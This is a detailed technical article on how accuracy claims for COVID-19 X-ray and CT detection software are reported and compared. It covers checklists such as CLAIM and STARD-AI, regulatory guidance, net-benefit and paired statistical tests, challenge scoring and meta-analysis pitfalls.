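CLAIM is the only one of these standards written specifically for medical images, and it has no item on the decision threshold, so a team could meet all 44 items without reporting its cutoff between positive and negative. TRIPOD+AI has such an item, but only for teams that develop a model. A team that tests another team's detector at a new hospital, as Ikenoue and colleagues did with Ali-M3, would not have to state the threshold, even though a shifted threshold does the most harm in that setting. STARD-AI requires both kinds of study to report the threshold and whether the team set it in advance or chose it after seeing the results.

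TRIPOD+AI has no item for a confusion table. It requires authors to report how many patients had the condition and how many did not. Readers can rebuild the table from those numbers if the authors also report sensitivity and specificity, but authors may report other measures instead. In the Minnesota live test, the table's four counts would have shown which group the 97% precision described.

STARD-AI is the most specific standard on the choice of patients. It requires authors to report how severe the disease was among the infected patients, what other diagnoses the uninfected patients had, and whether the share of infected patients in their data is what one would expect among the people the detector is for. Disease severity and other diagnoses can greatly change a detector's results, as the tests of RadGenX and the Kuwaiti detector showed. TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM have only general items on patients'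 characteristics.

CLAIM requires authors who have not tested their model on external data to say so and justify it. In the audit by Roberts and colleagues, 29 of the 37 deep-learning papers would have had to do this. CLAIM also recommends splitting the data by patient.

In the CLAIM update, Tejani and colleagues prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth" because the label on a medical image may be uncertain. They also discourage "validation", which machine-learning researchers often use to mean tuning but doctors may take to mean that the software has been shown to be right. A "validation accuracy" of 98% can therefore come from the same images that the developers used to choose their settings.

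All the standards cover confidence intervals, but a checklist cannot tell whether the intervals are correct. The Lombardy paper would meet the item.

### One figure in the abstract is enough

Many readers see only a paper's title and abstract, which the first item of STARD-AI covers. Authors meet it by identifying the paper as a study of an AI test's diagnostic accuracy and "reporting at least one measure of accuracy within title or abstract". "Accuracy" here broadly means agreement with the reference standard, so the share of correct answers would count, as would sensitivity or AUC. An abstract whose only performance figure was Alibaba's 96% would meet this item.

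The item probably exists to help people find such studies in databases, and one figure is enough for that. The paper would still have to include the threshold, the confusion table and the confidence intervals in its main text, so a careful reader could work out the other figures. But a journalist or hospital manager who reads only the abstract could see only the accuracy. The next item covers the structure of the abstract and refers authors to a separate guideline for details.

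TRIPOD+AI has a stricter checklist for abstracts. Authors should report the number of participants, the number who had the condition, and the model's performance with confidence intervals. From the first two numbers, a reader can calculate the accuracy of giving every participant the same diagnosis. But the checklist doesn't specify a performance measure, so authors could meet the performance requirement by reporting only accuracy with its confidence interval.

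Collins presented an analysis of 306,888 AUC values from about 97,000 abstracts of medical papers. More values than expected fell just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer than expected fell just below, which suggests that some researchers adjusted their analyses until the AUC passed a round number. Readers could not detect this from a full confusion table, but they might from a protocol published before the study. STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI both include an item on where to find the protocol, though authors can meet TRIPOD+AI's by stating that they did not prepare one.

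### Why no standard fixes the conditions of the test

None of these standards sets a common threshold, prevalence or set of test images. Two teams could test the same detector on different mixes of patients and report very different accuracies, and both papers could meet every item of STARD-AI. The standard still helps, because both papers would also include a table showing the same sensitivity and specificity.

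Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". The people who write the standards do not see this as a fault. In their view, a standard makes a report complete, and the investigators remain responsible for the design.

It makes sense not to require the same threshold or prevalence in every study. Hospital wards and screening programmes need different thresholds, so requiring everyone to use 0.5 would make results easier to compare but less useful to both. A fixed prevalence of 50% would match few clinics.

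A common test set would allow every detector to be tested on the same patients. CLAIM goes some way towards this, because authors who use open data should "use established splits to improve comparison", meaning the published division into training and test images. But a shared test set can hide large differences between detectors, as COVIDx did for those tested in Leeds. Roberts and colleagues also describe a problem they call community-wide overfitting. Even if each team keeps its test images separate from its training data, when many teams compete on the same images and publish their best results, the winning methods will partly be those that happen to suit those images.

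The argument about design is weaker when used to defend the first item of STARD-AI. Requiring abstracts to include sensitivity, specificity and the number of infected patients would not prescribe how to run a study, and reporting these figures would take one sentence.

### Tools that judge bias

A fully reported test can still be useless. DeGrave's Dataset I, for example, takes its infected and uninfected patients from separate sources. A team that used it and described it fully would meet the items on data sources in every standard in the table, but a reviewer using PROBAST would rate the study's participants at high risk of bias.

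Reviewers assess risk of bias with separate tools, and *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns against using them interchangeably with reporting checklists. PROBAST is for prediction models. Its 2025 successor, PROBAST+AI, separates questions about model development from questions about model testing. This separation helps with a detector like Ali-M3, whose developers published few details but which outside researchers tested carefully.

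Reviewers use QUADAS-2 to assess the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic tests. They check, among other things, whether the investigators recruited known cases and known non-cases separately, whether they set the threshold in advance, and whether the reference standard is likely to be right. An extension, QUADAS-C, is for studies that compare two tests. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* recommends using a reporting standard and a bias tool together, which seems sensible because reviewers can't judge the risk of bias when a paper leaves out the design.

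Some reviewers instead use the reporting checklists to score studies out of 44. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* proposes adding an official scoring system to CLAIM to measure study quality and bias. Tejani and colleagues note that they did not design CLAIM as a score. There is a good reason not to make it one, since a score would count a missing confusion table the same as a missing funding statement.

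A high CLAIM score also doesn't guarantee that a model was tested well. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for detecting inflammation around dental implants, found that papers met 73% of the applicable CLAIM items on average, and the best met 82.5%. None of the papers included an external test.

### Whether checklists change what authors write

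The broadest evidence is in *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025), which pools earlier reviews that had checked papers against the 2020 version of CLAIM. Among 421 papers published between 1997 and 2024, the median paper reported 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the papers left out a flow diagram, measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, estimates of diagnostic accuracy with their precision, and an analysis of the wrong answers. Readers need most of these items to check an accuracy figure.

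Papers published after the CLAIM checklist reported a larger share of the applicable items than earlier papers (P = 0.004), but not significantly more items. Neither measure rose with publication year after 2020, as both should have if authors had gradually adopted the checklist. The early gain may be due to CLAIM or to something else that changed at about the same time, since no journal assigned authors at random to use it. Flow diagrams and explanations of the sample size did become more common after 2020. The papers cover all of medical imaging, so they do not show whether reports on COVID-19 detectors in particular improved.

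Authors who say they used a checklist often provide no proof. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli examined 118 papers that cited the CLAIM checklist, in a study summarized in the European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*. Only 12 papers included a completed checklist, and another 70 mentioned following it without including one. The researchers checked the claims item by item and confirmed about 81% on average.

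A checklist attached to a paper can also have gaps. One study of an AI test that analysed acoustic features attached the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist but left 9 of its 48 entries blank. The blank entries included the sample size, the analysis of errors and fairness, the study's registration, and the availability of data and code. Some may not have applied, but every study has a sample size to explain. Blank entries are at least easier to see than omissions behind a general claim that a study followed the standard.

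### What regulators ask for

A company that wants to sell a detector also has to satisfy regulators. Roberts and colleagues wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would reject a 510(k) submission, the usual route for devices similar to one already on sale, if it lacked evidence that the detector's threshold was reliable. They gave no example of a rejection.

The FDA's nonbinding 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests recommends giving sensitivity and specificity together, with confidence intervals, and using those two terms only for comparisons with a reference standard. When the comparison is with some other test, companies should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". These are calculated the same way, but the names do not imply that the other test is right. The FDA also cautions that overall agreement, the counterpart of accuracy,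 changes with prevalence.

The same guidance advises against retesting only the patients on whom the new test and the comparison test disagree, and then correcting the results. In the example of 1,000 patients whose swabs find 70% of infections, the detector and the swab disagree on 220 patients. If a perfect test settled those cases, the detector would appear to be right about 915 patients instead of the true 900, because the 15 infections that both tests missed would still count as correct negatives. The corrected accuracy of 91.5% is much closer to the true 90% than the 78% measured against the swab alone, but with a perfect retest, any error of this kind overstates the detector's accuracy.

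The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results with confidence intervals, including for subgroups, but sets no minimum accuracy.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The manufacturer must declare that level, and the measures used, in the instructions for use. The article does not specify which measures to use or what level is appropriate, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

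## How to compare two detectors fairly

Reporting standards and regulators deal with one detector at a time, but a hospital usually has to choose between several. The review *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection* lists two in the same table. DeepCOVID-XR, Northwestern's detector, has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 92%, while CAD4COVID-XRay has 85% and 61% at its high-sensitivity setting. CAD4COVID-XRay misses fewer infections but raises more false alarms, so neither is clearly better. A reader can compare them more fairly in five steps.

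1. Rebuild each confusion table from the published rates and numbers of patients.
2. Check that the other published figures fit the tables.
3. Restate both results for 1,000 patients at one prevalence, ideally that of the place where the detector will be used.
4. Where the ROC curves allow it, set both detectors to the same sensitivity and compare their specificities.
5. Otherwise, work out how many extra false alarms the more sensitive detector raises for each extra infection it finds, and decide whether that price is acceptable.

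### Rebuilding and restating the results

Wehbe and colleagues published DeepCOVID-XR's counts for 300 patients, but Murphy and colleagues reported CAD4COVID-XRay's results as percentages, so its counts have to be calculated. With 223 infected and 231 uninfected patients, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 61% mean that it found about 190 infections and correctly cleared about 141 patients. These counts reproduce the published positive and negative predictive values of 68% and 81%, so the reported percentages are consistent with each other.

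At a prevalence of 10%, the published rates give these results.

| Per 1,000 patients, 100 infected | DeepCOVID-XR | CAD4COVID-XRay |
|---|---|---|
| Infections found | 71 | 85 |
| Infections missed | 29 | 15 |
| False alarms | 72 | 351 |
| Correctly cleared | 828 | 549 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 63.4% |

The two detectors had accuracies of 82% and 73% on their own test sets, where about half the patients were infected. At 10% prevalence, the gap between them grows from nine points to 26.

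### Comparing at the same sensitivity

Murphy and colleagues also listed CAD4COVID-XRay's specificity at each radiologist's sensitivity. At 71% sensitivity, its specificity was 81%, compared with 92% for DeepCOVID-XR. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, both would find 71 of the 100 infections, but CAD4COVID-XRay would raise 171 false alarms and DeepCOVID-XR 72. If these figures are taken at face value, DeepCOVID-XR is better at this sensitivity.

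A hospital that can't accept 29 missed infections in every 100 needs to know DeepCOVID-XR's error rates at higher sensitivities. Outside an online appendix, Wehbe and colleagues gave numerical rates only at its threshold of 0.5. That leaves a choice between DeepCOVID-XR at that threshold and CAD4COVID-XRay at 85% sensitivity, which depends on how the hospital weighs missed infections against false alarms.

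### Pricing the difference

At 10% prevalence, CAD4COVID-XRay finds 14 more infections per 1,000 patients but raises 279 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra infection found. That ratio falls as infection becomes more common.

| Infected | Extra infections found per 1,000 | Extra false alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per extra infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 295 | 42 |
| 10% | 14 | 279 | 20 |
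| 20% | 28 | 248 | 9 |
| 50% | 70 | 155 | 2 |

Whether 20 false alarms is too many depends on what the hospital does after a positive result. Suppose it would isolate anyone whose risk of infection was at least t. At a risk of exactly t, isolating and not isolating are equally good, so the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss must be t / (1 − t). A hospital that isolates anyone with at least a 5% risk, for example, implicitly treats one missed infection as being as harmful as 19 false alarms.

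Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of answer in one unit, infections found. With TP for infections found, FP for false alarms and N for the number of patients,

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Isolating nobody has a net benefit of zero. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence.

| Hospital isolates at a risk of | DeepCOVID-XR | CAD4COVID-XRay | Isolate everybody |
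|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69.5 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| 4% | 68.0 | 70.4 | 62.5 |
| 10% | 63.0 | 46.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 53.0 | −2.8 | −125 |

The two detectors tie when 14 = 279 × t / (1 − t), which gives t = 14/293, or about 4.8%. CAD4COVID-XRay is better between about 2.7% and 4.8%, and isolating everybody is better below that range. The lower limit is the risk of infection that remains after a negative result from CAD4COVID-XRay (15 infected among 564 people cleared). If that risk is high enough to justify isolation, the detector's result can't change the decision.

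So CAD4COVID-XRay at this setting is the best choice only for a hospital that would act on a risk between 2.7% and 4.8%. DeepCOVID-XR is the best choice from 4.8% up to about 50%, which is its positive predictive value. These limits are imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for DeepCOVID-XR's sensitivity runs from 63% to 79%. Across that interval alone, the number of false alarms per extra infection detected ranges from 13 to 47.

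### Why the result is still weak

This arithmetic assumes that both detectors would keep their sensitivity and specificity on the same patients, but they were tested on different ones. CAD4COVID-XRay's test X-rays came from people arriving at a Dutch emergency department, and the researchers excluded images taken only to check the position of a tube. DeepCOVID-XR's came from a community hospital near Chicago, where every frontal X-ray from the study period was eligible, including those from later in a hospital stay. Of the 324 infected patients in its full test set, 237 were inpatients. Lung damage is most extensive 10 to 12 days after symptoms begin, so COVID-19 is probably easier to recognize on later X-rays.

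The choice of uninfected patients matters just as much. Gichoya (2020), in *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, ran COVID-Net, one of the detectors later tested in Leeds, on two American X-ray collections. COVID-Net raised false alarms on 55.3% of one collection and 23.4% of the other. Its specificity therefore differed by 32 points between the two, about as much as the 31-point gap between DeepCOVID-XR and CAD4COVID-XRay.

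Radiologists read both sets of X-rays, and their accuracy gives a rough idea of how hard each set was. Counting only "consistent with COVID-19" as a positive reading, the six Dutch readers averaged 66% sensitivity and 81% specificity, and the five American readers averaged 69% and 86%. If the two groups were equally skilled, the American X-rays were easier, which explains part of DeepCOVID-XR's lead. The majority votes are weaker evidence of this, because the Dutch vote was nearly as good overall, with about 77% sensitivity and 80% specificity (calculated from its predictive values), compared with 70% and 89% for the American vote.

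Wehbe and colleagues called DeepCOVID-XR's AUC of 0.90 "superior" to CAD4COVID-XRay's 0.81, but acknowledged that differences between the patients might explain part of the gap. Without testing both detectors on the same patients, nobody can tell how large that part is.

### Testing both on the same patients

van Ginneken (2020), in *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Chest Radiographs*, called for comparisons between the published detectors and said that a team was running DeepCOVID-XR and CAD4COVID-XRay on the Dutch test set. (van Ginneken had co-written the CAD4COVID-XRay study and held stock in its maker.) Such a test needs software that outsiders can run. Northwestern had released DeepCOVID-XR's trained settings, but the developers of CV19-Net had shared code without them, so nobody else could use it on new images.

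Testing both detectors on the same patients removes the differences between patients and also makes the statistics much more sensitive. For yes-or-no answers, the usual method is the McNemar test. Among the infected patients, let b be the number whom only the first detector found and c the number whom only the second found. Patients whom both found, or both missed, don't help to separate the two and drop out. The test statistic is

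(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the detectors are equally sensitive, b and c should differ only by chance, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A second test on the uninfected patients compares the detectors' specificities.

DeepCOVID-XR's comparison with the American radiologists shows how much it helps to test both on the same patients. The detector found 95 of 134 infected patients and one radiologist found 81. The P value, the chance of a difference at least that large between equally sensitive readers, was below 0.001. A value that low means the two disagreed on at most 18 of the 134 patients. With 18 disagreements, the detector alone found 16 patients, the radiologist alone found 2, and the test statistic is 14²/18 = 10.9. If the radiologist's 81 had come from a different group of 134 patients, the same two percentages would have given a P value of about 0.07, which most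 researchers would not call statistically significant.

For AUCs the equivalent is the DeLong test. Take each infected patient and work out the share of uninfected patients who scored lower, first with detector A and then with detector B. Call the difference between those two shares d. For each uninfected patient, let e be the corresponding difference in the share of infected patients who scored higher. With m infected and n uninfected patients,

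z = (AUC of A − AUC of B) / √(variance of d / m + variance of e / n)

and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If both detectors find the same patients difficult, the differences are small, the denominator shrinks, and the test can pick up a smaller gap in AUC.

The African study of CAD4COVID-XRay shows how comparing detectors on different patients can mislead. Murphy and colleagues also tested software that reads white blood cell counts, alone or together with the X-ray score. In one of their two trials, the AUC was 0.74 for blood counts alone and 0.65 for the combination, but the 0.74 came from 1,639 people and the 0.65 from the 1,382 who had both tests. On those 1,382 people, blood counts alone had an AUC of 0.69, so more than half of the apparent loss came from the change of patients. The remaining difference was not significant (DeLong test, P = 0.16).

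Drozdov and colleagues used the stronger design in Glasgow. They ran DeepCOVID-XR and COVID-Net on the same 3,289 emergency X-rays as their own detector, CovIx, and compared the results with both tests. Only 7.6% of those X-rays came from infected patients, a much more realistic share than in most studies. The comparison still favoured CovIx, because it had trained on X-rays from the same Scottish health board and the other two had not. A hospital choosing between finished products should first reset every threshold on local tuning data, then compare the products on images that none of the developers has seen.

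Statistical significance alone does not determine which detector a hospital should choose. One detector can be significantly more sensitive but significantly less specific than the other on the same patients, and the hospital then has to weigh the extra cases detected against the extra false positives.

### Shared-test challenges

Public competitions test many detectors on the same hidden images. The longest series for COVID-19 began in 2021 and uses chest CT scans. It ranks entries by macro F1 over two classes, infected and uninfected, according to *A hybrid deep learning framework for Covid-19 detection via 3D Chest CT* (2021). In the first year, the uninfected class included both healthy people and patients with other lung damage, as *COVID Detection in Chest CTs* (2021) explains.

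| Year | Entry | Images | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Winner | Test | 90.4% |
| 2022 | Joint winners | Test | 89.1% |
| 2024 | One team | Tuning | 94% |
| 2025 | One team | Tuning | 94.7% |
| 2026 | Runner-up | Test, average of four hospitals | 75.1% |

*Enhanced detection of the presence and severity of COVID-19 from CT scans* (2023) reports the winning scores for 2021 and 2022. The 2024 figure comes from *Advancing COVID-19 Detection in 3D CT Scans* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), and the 2025 figure from *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling* (Lee, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 and 2025 figures are for images that teams used while developing their software, so they don't show that detectors improved after 2022. The low 2026 score doesn't show that detectors got worse, because the organizers had begun scoring each hospital separately.

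Macro F1 rewards finding the rarer class more than accuracy does. *CMC v2* (2022) reports that one of the joint winners in 2022 had an F1 of only 80.9% for infected patients. Its macro F1, the average of the scores for the two classes, was 89.1%, so its F1 for uninfected patients must have been 97.3%. The two class scores imply an accuracy of about 95%, but also about 47 wrong answers for every 100 infections found, which readers would not guess from the accuracy or the macro F1 alone.

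Macro F1 weights missed infections and false alarms equally within each class, regardless of the detector's purpose. At 10% prevalence, DeepCOVID-XR would score 0.76 and CAD4COVID-XRay 0.53. A challenge that ranks detectors by macro F1 would therefore put DeepCOVID-XR far ahead, even though a hospital that isolates anyone with at least a 4% risk of infection would do better with CAD4COVID-XRay.

Averaging macro F1 over hospitals can also mislead if one hospital has no infected patients in the test. *Halfway to 3D* (2026), the runner-up's paper, reports one version that scored 0.910, 0.691, 0.493 and 0.869 at the four hospitals. Two other versions scored 0.495 and 0.496 at the third hospital, which the team described as challenging for all its methods. A lack of infected patients may be a simpler explanation. In the data that *A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification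 from Chest CT Scans* (2026) describes, one hospital had 39 infected scans for training and none for tuning. If it also had none in the test, a single false alarm would make the F1 for infected patients zero, and macro F1 could not exceed 0.5 however good the detector was. A score of 0.493 would then mean a false-positive rate of about 3%, which is a good result. But a detector could get the same score if the test included a handful of infected patients there and it missed them all, and macro F1 alone doesn't show which happened.

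The runner-up's 0.751 was also the best score among several versions the team tried on the test images, and the simplest version scored 0.741. Picking the best version after seeing the test scores can account for part of a 0.01 gain like this.

Another large competition, in 2020, drew more than 1,000 registered teams but asked them to outline damaged areas of lung on CT scans rather than decide who was infected. *Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic* reports that this software was also less robust on images from outside the development data.

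### What a pooled figure means

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 32 papers on CT detectors in a meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance of corona virus disease 2019 chest computer tomography image recognition*. They report a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% in their conclusion, but 87% and 85% in their abstract. The conclusion's figures are probably right, because they match the paper's diagnostic odds ratio of 49 (the odds of a positive result in infected patients divided by the odds in uninfected ones). The abstract's figures would give a ratio of 38.

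The abstract reports 51,392 confirmed patients, but the paper's own list of studies adds up to 7,926, at least 926 of whom had some other pneumonia according to the footnotes. The likely reason is that many papers tested several networks on the same scans and the analysis counted those scans each time. The analysis included 36 results for one type of network, ResNet, from 20 papers. Three of the studies also have exactly 349 infected and 397 uninfected cases, so they probably used the same public collection. Counting the same images repeatedly makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The ranking of ResNet first among the networks is also questionable because the networks were tested on different patients, as DeepCOVID-XR and CAD4COVID-XRay were.

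The standard way to pool such studies is the bivariate model. It assumes that each study has its own true sensitivity and specificity, which the study measures with some random error because it has a limited number of patients. The model converts each rate x to its log odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), so that estimated rates stay between 0% and 100%, and treats each study's true pair as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution. This distribution has a mean and a spread for each rate, and a correlation between the two. The correlation is often negative, because a team that chooses a lower threshold gets higher sensitivity and lower specificity. The pooled sensitivity and specificity are the two means, converted back to percentages.

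A meta-analysis can estimate average sensitivity precisely even when sensitivity varies widely between studies. Suppose the pooled sensitivity is 88% and the true sensitivities have a standard deviation of one on the log-odds scale. With 100 independent results, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 86% to 90%, but the true sensitivities of 95% of detectors would range from 51% to 98%. A hospital buying one detector needs the second range. Wang and colleagues reported that 99.5% of the variation between their results was beyond what chance would produce, so the range must be wide.

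Tzeng, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest X-ray for the Diagnosis of COVID-19*, pooled nine X-ray studies and got 94.7% sensitivity and 96.1% specificity. They also tested whether the nine sensitivities could be equal, and did the same for the specificities. If the studies differed only by chance, each test statistic would be around 8, but they were 297 for sensitivity and 582 for specificity. The authors still wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that the tools are useful.

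They were somewhat reassured that the diagnostic odds ratio did not vary significantly between studies. But detectors with opposite weaknesses can have the same odds ratio or the same MCC. Seven of the nine studies had also collected known cases and known non-cases separately, and only two had an external test. Cochrane's pooled sensitivity and specificity for people reading X-rays were both 73%. A lead of more than 20 points on both measures is more likely to come from the choice of test images than from the software.

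### Targets set in advance

Tuberculosis software offers a better model. In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) set minimums of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity in its target profile for a triage test. This is a cheap first test used to decide who gets a laboratory test. Researchers could then set each X-ray product to 90% sensitivity on the same patients and see whether its specificity reached 70%, so no developer could pass by trading one rate for the other.

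CAD4COVID-XRay would fall short of the minimums for both sensitivity and specificity at its 85% setting. DeepCOVID-XR would meet the specificity minimum but not the sensitivity minimum, though a lower threshold might raise its sensitivity enough.

WHO's September 2020 profile for rapid COVID-19 tests was stricter on specificity, requiring at least 97%, along with at least 80% sensitivity. Neither detector comes close to meeting both minimums. The rapid antigen test that Murphy and colleagues used in Lesotho also fell short, with 98% specificity but only 65% sensitivity. The profile is for diagnostic tests, though. An X-ray detector used only to decide who waits in a side room for a swab result is more like a tuberculosis triage test, and could reasonably have a lower specificity.

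A fixed minimum ignores prevalence and how narrowly a detector fails. A detector with 89% sensitivity and 95% specificity would fail the tuberculosis target, while one with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would pass. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the detector that failed would miss one more infection but raise 225 fewer false alarms. Targets therefore work best as a first filter, followed by a comparison of net benefit at the local prevalence among the detectors that pass or nearly pass.

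### A minimum report

The reporting checklists have dozens of items, but a comparison needs far fewer. The table lists the items needed and shows them for DeepCOVID-XR's test on 300 patients.

| Item | DeepCOVID-XR |
|---|---|
| What a positive answer leads to | Isolation and further testing |
| Where, when and how the patients were chosen | One hospital that supplied no training images; people tested for COVID-19, February to April 2020; 300 X-rays at random, one per patient |
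| Infected patients, and how ill they were | 134; in the full test set, 73% of infected patients were inpatients |
| Uninfected patients, and what else they had | 166; probably a range of conditions, with no counts |
| Reference standard and its timing | Any positive RT-PCR or recorded diagnosis during the same episode of care, before or after the X-ray |
| Threshold, and how it was set | 0.5; no reason given in the main paper |
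| Confusion table | 95 found, 39 missed, 14 false alarms, 152 cleared |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with 95% confidence intervals | 71% (63 to 79) and 92% (87 to 96) |
| AUC, with 95% confidence interval | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) |
| Accuracy, beside that of one answer for everybody | 82%, against 55% |
| Predictive values at the prevalence of the intended clinic | At 10%: about 50% for a positive answer, 97% for a negative one |
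| Rival tested on the same patients, with paired tests | Five radiologists; no other detector |
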